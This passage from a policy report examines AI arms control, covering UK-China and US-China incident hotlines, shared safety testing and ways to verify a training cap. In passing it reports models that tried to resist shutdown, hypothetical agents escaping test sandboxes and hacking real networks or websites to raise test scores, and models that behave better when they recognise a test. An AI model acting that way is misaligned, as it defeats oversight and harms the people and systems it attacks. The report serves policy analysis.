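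The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. An order against all five companies would mean that none had to stop first, and it wouldn't require a vote in Congress. But it would be a complete stop in America alone. A lead of 3 to 12 months would then last only 3 to 12 months, because a Californian court has no power over laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou. The plaintiffs would also have to persuade a judge that developing a model can be an unfair business practice, which is a very different claim from false advertising.

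Part of their evidence comes from the defendants, because the complaint cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Speaking frankly about the danger now carries a legal risk, so executives may decide to say less, which would deprive the public of some of its best information. But OpenAI and Anthropic can't go completely quiet. American securities rules require companies to tell investors about serious risks to their business before selling shares to the public, and Nolan notes that these two may have to list human extinction as one of those risks.

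## December 2026: MI6 calls for talks with China, and how a deal could be checked

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, proposed talks with China, where neither her service nor a Californian court can give orders to laboratories. She told the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, that Britain and China could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and the principle that humans must stay in control (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

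Metreweli acknowledged that China challenges Britain's security. But Chinese laboratories are among the leading publishers of open-weight models, and "released models cannot be recalled", she said. In August, Alibaba had reported more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months. Regulating British companies can't protect Britain from a dangerous Chinese model.

She also called recursive self-improvement "imminent" and wanted safeguards in place before AI's abilities outgrow human control, as AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reported. "Imminent" could mean several things. AI already speeds up AI research, and METR estimates the factor at Anthropic to be about 1.9, but no company has announced a system that does all of that research without people. Six days before the speech, the directors of Britain's AI Security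 Institute had warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI doing AI research could bring serious security risks sooner, according to *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in the newsletter The Intellectualist. Metreweli said MI6 had a "privileged view" of the technology, but outsiders can't tell how much of her warning rests on secret intelligence and how much on what the institute had already told the government.

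### Her three requests to developers

Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

She also wanted developers to give defenders priority when a model has serious offensive abilities. If a new model can find 900 dangerous flaws in common software, and the software's makers can fix 30 a day, a 30-day head start would let them fix all 900. A hospital that takes two more months to install the fixes would still be exposed. Countries would find it hard to agree on who counts as a defender. Hospitals in Shanghai and Chicago may run the same software, and if only America's friends get the model early, Chinese officials will probably see the head start as a military advantage.

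Her last request was to keep a human at the decision point as AI systems gain autonomy. That person needs enough time to decide. If an agent sends 600 approval requests an hour, its supervisor has six seconds for each and will soon approve nearly everything.

### Why two MI6 chiefs drew different lessons

Alex Younger, Metreweli's predecessor but one, warned at CogX in 2023 that rules which made innovation too difficult would leave Britain dependent on China. He and Metreweli both expected law to lag behind the technology. Younger saw this as a reason to be cautious about rules, whereas Metreweli concluded that developers should not wait for a law to compel them. Younger was talking about economic dependence and Metreweli mainly about accidents and misuse, so a government could follow the advice of both by supporting its own AI companies and setting up a hotline.

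Much of the evidence was new. In 2023 no model could complete the British institute's expert-level hacking challenges. Four days before the Doha speech, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network. AI agents had also broken into real companies during tests. In the week of the speech, Burnham revealed that a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had been "AI-enabled"; some of the department's services were still offline a week later. Lin also notes that Anthropic told investors in its October share-sale filing that AI models, including its own, had tried to resist shutdown, and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

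Another difference is that Younger had retired and could speak for himself, while Metreweli runs MI6 and spoke days after Burnham had warned that AI might outrun human control. Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to reach a global agreement that she called "AI for Good". She was in charge of technology at MI6 before becoming its chief, which may have made her quicker to take the subject seriously.

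The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded to her on the same day. He said AI was "like any technology", something that people have to direct towards the right things, and talked about curing disease and securing food and water. The CIA and MI6 work closely together, and each chief sounded much like the leader they serve, so the difference in tone probably reflects their governments' positions more than different intelligence. That makes Metreweli's speech good evidence of British policy, but weaker evidence that intelligence officers in general have changed their minds.

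### What a hotline call would contain

America and China had already agreed on such a channel when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their wording is nearly identical, except that the American text uses Donald Trump's term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

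Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a hacking test and gets into the computers of a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an attack from American servers and can't know that nobody ordered it. In a useful call, the caller would tell them when the agent got out, which network addresses it is using, what it was trying to do and whether the company has stopped it. The caller might also ask the port to block those addresses and keep its records, and would fix a time for the next call. None of this requires the company to reveal the model's weights or how it was trained.

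The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a precedent. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to tell others if an accident may send radioactive material across a border, and to report when and where the accident happened and its likely cause.

A radiation leak is easier to explain than a cyberattack, because nobody suspects a government of blowing up its own reactor to harm a neighbour. A government that had ordered an attack on the port could call and blame a runaway agent. If the attack then stopped at the promised minute, that would show the caller could stop it, but not that it had been an accident. The Chinese side would want the agent's logs, and even those could be forged. The excuse would soon lose its value if a government used it repeatedly, so the channel is most believable the first few times.

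A crisis call also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which may make such calls more likely to be answered.

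The more basic limit of a hotline is that nobody can report what they haven't noticed. A hotline would not have brought an earlier warning of the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did.

### What should count as an incident

A rule that required a call only after damage in another country would cover the June breach of Australia's Medicare portal but not the one at Hugging Face, an American company. But an agent that attacks a website to improve its test score could just as easily attack a Chinese one. Requiring a call whenever an agent leaves its test environment would cover both cases, and many harmless ones. OpenAI has published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from two months. If ten developers each had eight cases a month, officials would get 80 calls a month and would soon stop treating them as urgent.

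Two kinds of report would solve most of this. Governments could phone each other only about events that may reach the other country within hours, such as an agent that is still loose or the theft of a dangerous model's weights. A written report every month or so could cover escapes that a company has already contained. Those near misses are worth reporting because other developers can then fix the same weakness before something gets out.

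A rival can also learn from the reports which models are weak, so governments will be tempted to write vaguely. A neutral body could collect the reports and publish the patterns without the names, much as aviation bodies do with pilots' accounts of near collisions. China and America would first have to agree on one, which they have not done.

### What rivals could test together

In a speech in November, before that month's summit in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected America and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

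The easiest joint test would use an open-weight model, which both sides can already download. An American and a Chinese team could each run the same test on it and compare results. If one team found that the model escaped from a sandbox in 30 per cent of runs and the other found 5 per cent, they would know that their methods differed and could look for the reason. Neither team would reveal anything about its country's secret models. Once the results agreed, each side could test its unreleased models at home and report the scores, and the other would at least know what the scores meant.

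A government that received another government's test scores would not know whether they were true. The other government could report a score from a safer version of the model or leave out a bad run. An evaluator from a third country could question the model online, which would reveal its answers without exposing its weights, but the developer would still choose which model answered. Models may also recognise a test and behave better in it, whoever runs it.

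Rivals can share some AI tests more safely than others. Testing whether an agent stops when told to is useful and reveals little. A test of whether a model can design a biological weapon contains hints about how to do it, and a hacking test may depend on software flaws that a spy agency wants to keep secret. America has made sharing harder by classifying the hacking test that decides which models fall under its June order. Its officials won't show that test to American companies, so they are unlikely to show it to China.

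### What China has said and done

Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI at least as readily as British ones. Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Dalian in June that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delay regulation, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi, who said in Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, with Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

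China has held this position since at least October 2023, when its government's Global AI Governance Initiative asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The initiative also opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI. America had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China for a year by then, so the complaint was understandable. China would probably raise it again in any negotiation over how much computing power each side may use.

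China's agreement with America is modest. Its cabinet, the State Council, announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which commits nobody to change anything. Wu describes the foreign ministry's one-page account of the summit as light on details. In November the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences carefully, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

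After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is one side's account, and "involved" is loose enough to include an officer who approves every target the software suggests. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

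China's conduct gives reason for both hope and suspicion. It agreed to an incident channel within weeks of the summer's break-ins becoming an international issue, but its companies keep publishing the weights of powerful models, which neither government can recall. According to Goldstein, Anthropic in February accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude. A competitor's accusation against three companies is poor evidence of how the Chinese state would treat a treaty, but American senators are likely to remember it when they vote on one.

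### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Unlike hotlines and shared tests, a limit on training would restrict what both countries could build, so each would want to know that the other was complying. Goldstein lists monitoring and verification among the "perhaps insuperable" requirements of AI arms control. The difficulty of both depends on the size of the training run.

Suppose the two countries ban any training run of more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size would take about 320,000 chips 90 days. With cooling, each chip might draw 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would use about 450 megawatts, roughly as much as 375,000 American homes, and would be very hard to hide.

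A cheat with 20,000 secret chips would need only 28 megawatts of power, which a large factory might use, but would take four years to finish a hidden project. Inspectors therefore have to find the project before it is done, but they don't have to find every chip.

| Method | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many chips factories made and who has them | Smuggled chips, chips sold before the count began, and working chips that an owner has reported as broken |
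| Data-centre inspection | Whether a declared site has the right chips and what they are doing | Undeclared sites, and training disguised as work for customers |
| Power use | Large loads, from grid records or from waste heat that satellites can see | Small sites, sites beside heavy industry, and what the computers are for |
| On-chip reporting | How long a group of chips worked on one job | Old chips, altered chips, and chips from makers outside the scheme |
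| Whistleblowers | What a secret project is trying to do | Projects with very few staff, or in countries where informers face prison |
| Intelligence | Plans and sites that nobody declared | Whatever the spies fail to collect |

Small errors in chip counts matter. If a country owns 5 million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them, the remaining 50,000 are enough to finish the forbidden run in about 19 months.

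Inspectors inside a data centre have to distinguish training a model from running it for customers. This used to be fairly easy, because training needed thousands of chips constantly exchanging data at very high speed. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding its successes, and most of that work looks like ordinary use. Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training that inspectors could test by repeating parts of it. If they got the same results, the record would be credible. But the inspectors would see some of the developer's most valuable secrets unless they repeated the training on a sealed machine that both countries trusted.

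On-chip reporting has a similar trust problem. Most of the best AI chips are American designs, and a chip that reports on its owner would look much like a back door to a Chinese official. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain alleged security risks of this kind in its H20 chips. China would be more likely to accept such reporting on chips it had designed itself, but America would not trust those chips. The two sides could perhaps design a separate monitoring device together and attach it to the cables between chips.

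Whistleblowers can explain what the machines are for, which satellites cannot. If 300 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 78 per cent. If the risk of punishment cuts each person's chance to 1 in 2,000, the figure falls to 14 per cent. It also falls to 14 per cent if each person's chance stays at 1 in 200 but AI does most of the research and only 30 people need to know, so the automation that an agreement would be meant to slow also makes a project easier to keep secret.

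Intelligence agencies can look for the sites that a cheating country leaves off the list, and MI6 recruits people who would know about them. But an agency can rarely publish its evidence without exposing the person who supplied it. So a government may be certain that its rival is cheating but unable to prove it to anyone else.

### When the same model needs fewer chips

More efficient training weakens every check that relies on counting computers. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to get the same result, then after two years the hidden 20,000 chips can train a match for the forbidden model in just over five months instead of four years. Annual inspectors, who would have had four chances to catch the longer project, might miss the shorter one because it could start and finish between their visits.

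The two governments could lower the limit to keep up. After the same two years it would have to fall by a factor of nine, to the output of about 36,000 chips over 90 days. The original limit would affect a handful of laboratories, but many more companies could reach the lower one, so inspectors would have to visit many more buildings and interfere with more ordinary business.

Developers can also make models more capable without a large training run. They can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, as Anthropic suspected the three start-ups of doing, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem. Neither method would exceed a cap on training. Efficiency therefore limits how long a cap can be useful, even if nobody cheats. A cap might still provide the year or two that Dario Amodei wants if inspections begin early, while training dangerous models still requires enormous sites.

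### Would either side cheat?

Many security experts expect cheating, and the Soviet Union set a strong precedent. It joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975 without any inspection system, and secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The West had suspicions, but learned the programme's true scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. A human source did expose the cheating, but it took 14 years, which would be far too late for AI.

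Supporters of a limit can answer that the treaty failed for lack of inspections, and that germs grow in an ordinary laboratory while the largest AI models need a power station. The second point is true for now, but will gradually stop being true as training becomes more efficient.

The suspicion is mutual. Bessent told CNBC in May that he didn't think there would be talks if China were ahead, and that America would put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This gives Chinese officials some reason to think that America wants a deal that preserves its lead. In September, Trump also gave preserving that lead as his reason for resisting new guardrails. By the same logic, Americans would have a reason to leave the deal if China overtook them.

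Cheating is much less dangerous under the measures Metreweli named than under a limit on training. If China hides an incident, Britain is no worse off than without a hotline, except that it may have relaxed a little. If China secretly breaks a training limit, the countries that kept to it will have lost months of progress that they may not recover. This is a good reason to start with hotlines and tests, but it doesn't justify delaying work on inspection. MAIM's supporters need that work too, since they can't threaten to sabotage a project they can't identify.

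### How fast could a deal come?

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, and the governments did not decide whether it would be binding. America had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

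At that pace, if diplomats took up a limit on training in January 2027, they would have a draft in about 2042. The median security practitioner in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey expected superintelligence by 2038.

That comparison is probably too gloomy. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one unwilling government can hold up the others, but a deal on frontier AI could begin with two countries. America and China agreed on their incident channel in September, and Bessent expected further talks on it in November. The Chernobyl convention took five months because a disaster had just shown everybody why they needed it. But like the AI channel, it was an agreement to share information, and no government had to give up a weapon or an industry.

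The first nuclear test ban may be a better guide to limiting AI training. America, Britain and the Soviet Union spent years negotiating how many on-site inspections to allow annually, but never agreed. In 1963 they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests alone. Governments that wanted a quick deal on AI could similarly cap only training runs that need hundreds of megawatts, and rely on testing and incident reports for smaller ones. The cap would have gaps from the start, and more efficient training would widen them every year.

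Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. A year is long enough to agree on what belongs in a hotline call, and perhaps on a shared set of tests, but probably not to get American and Chinese inspectors into data centres in each other's countries.
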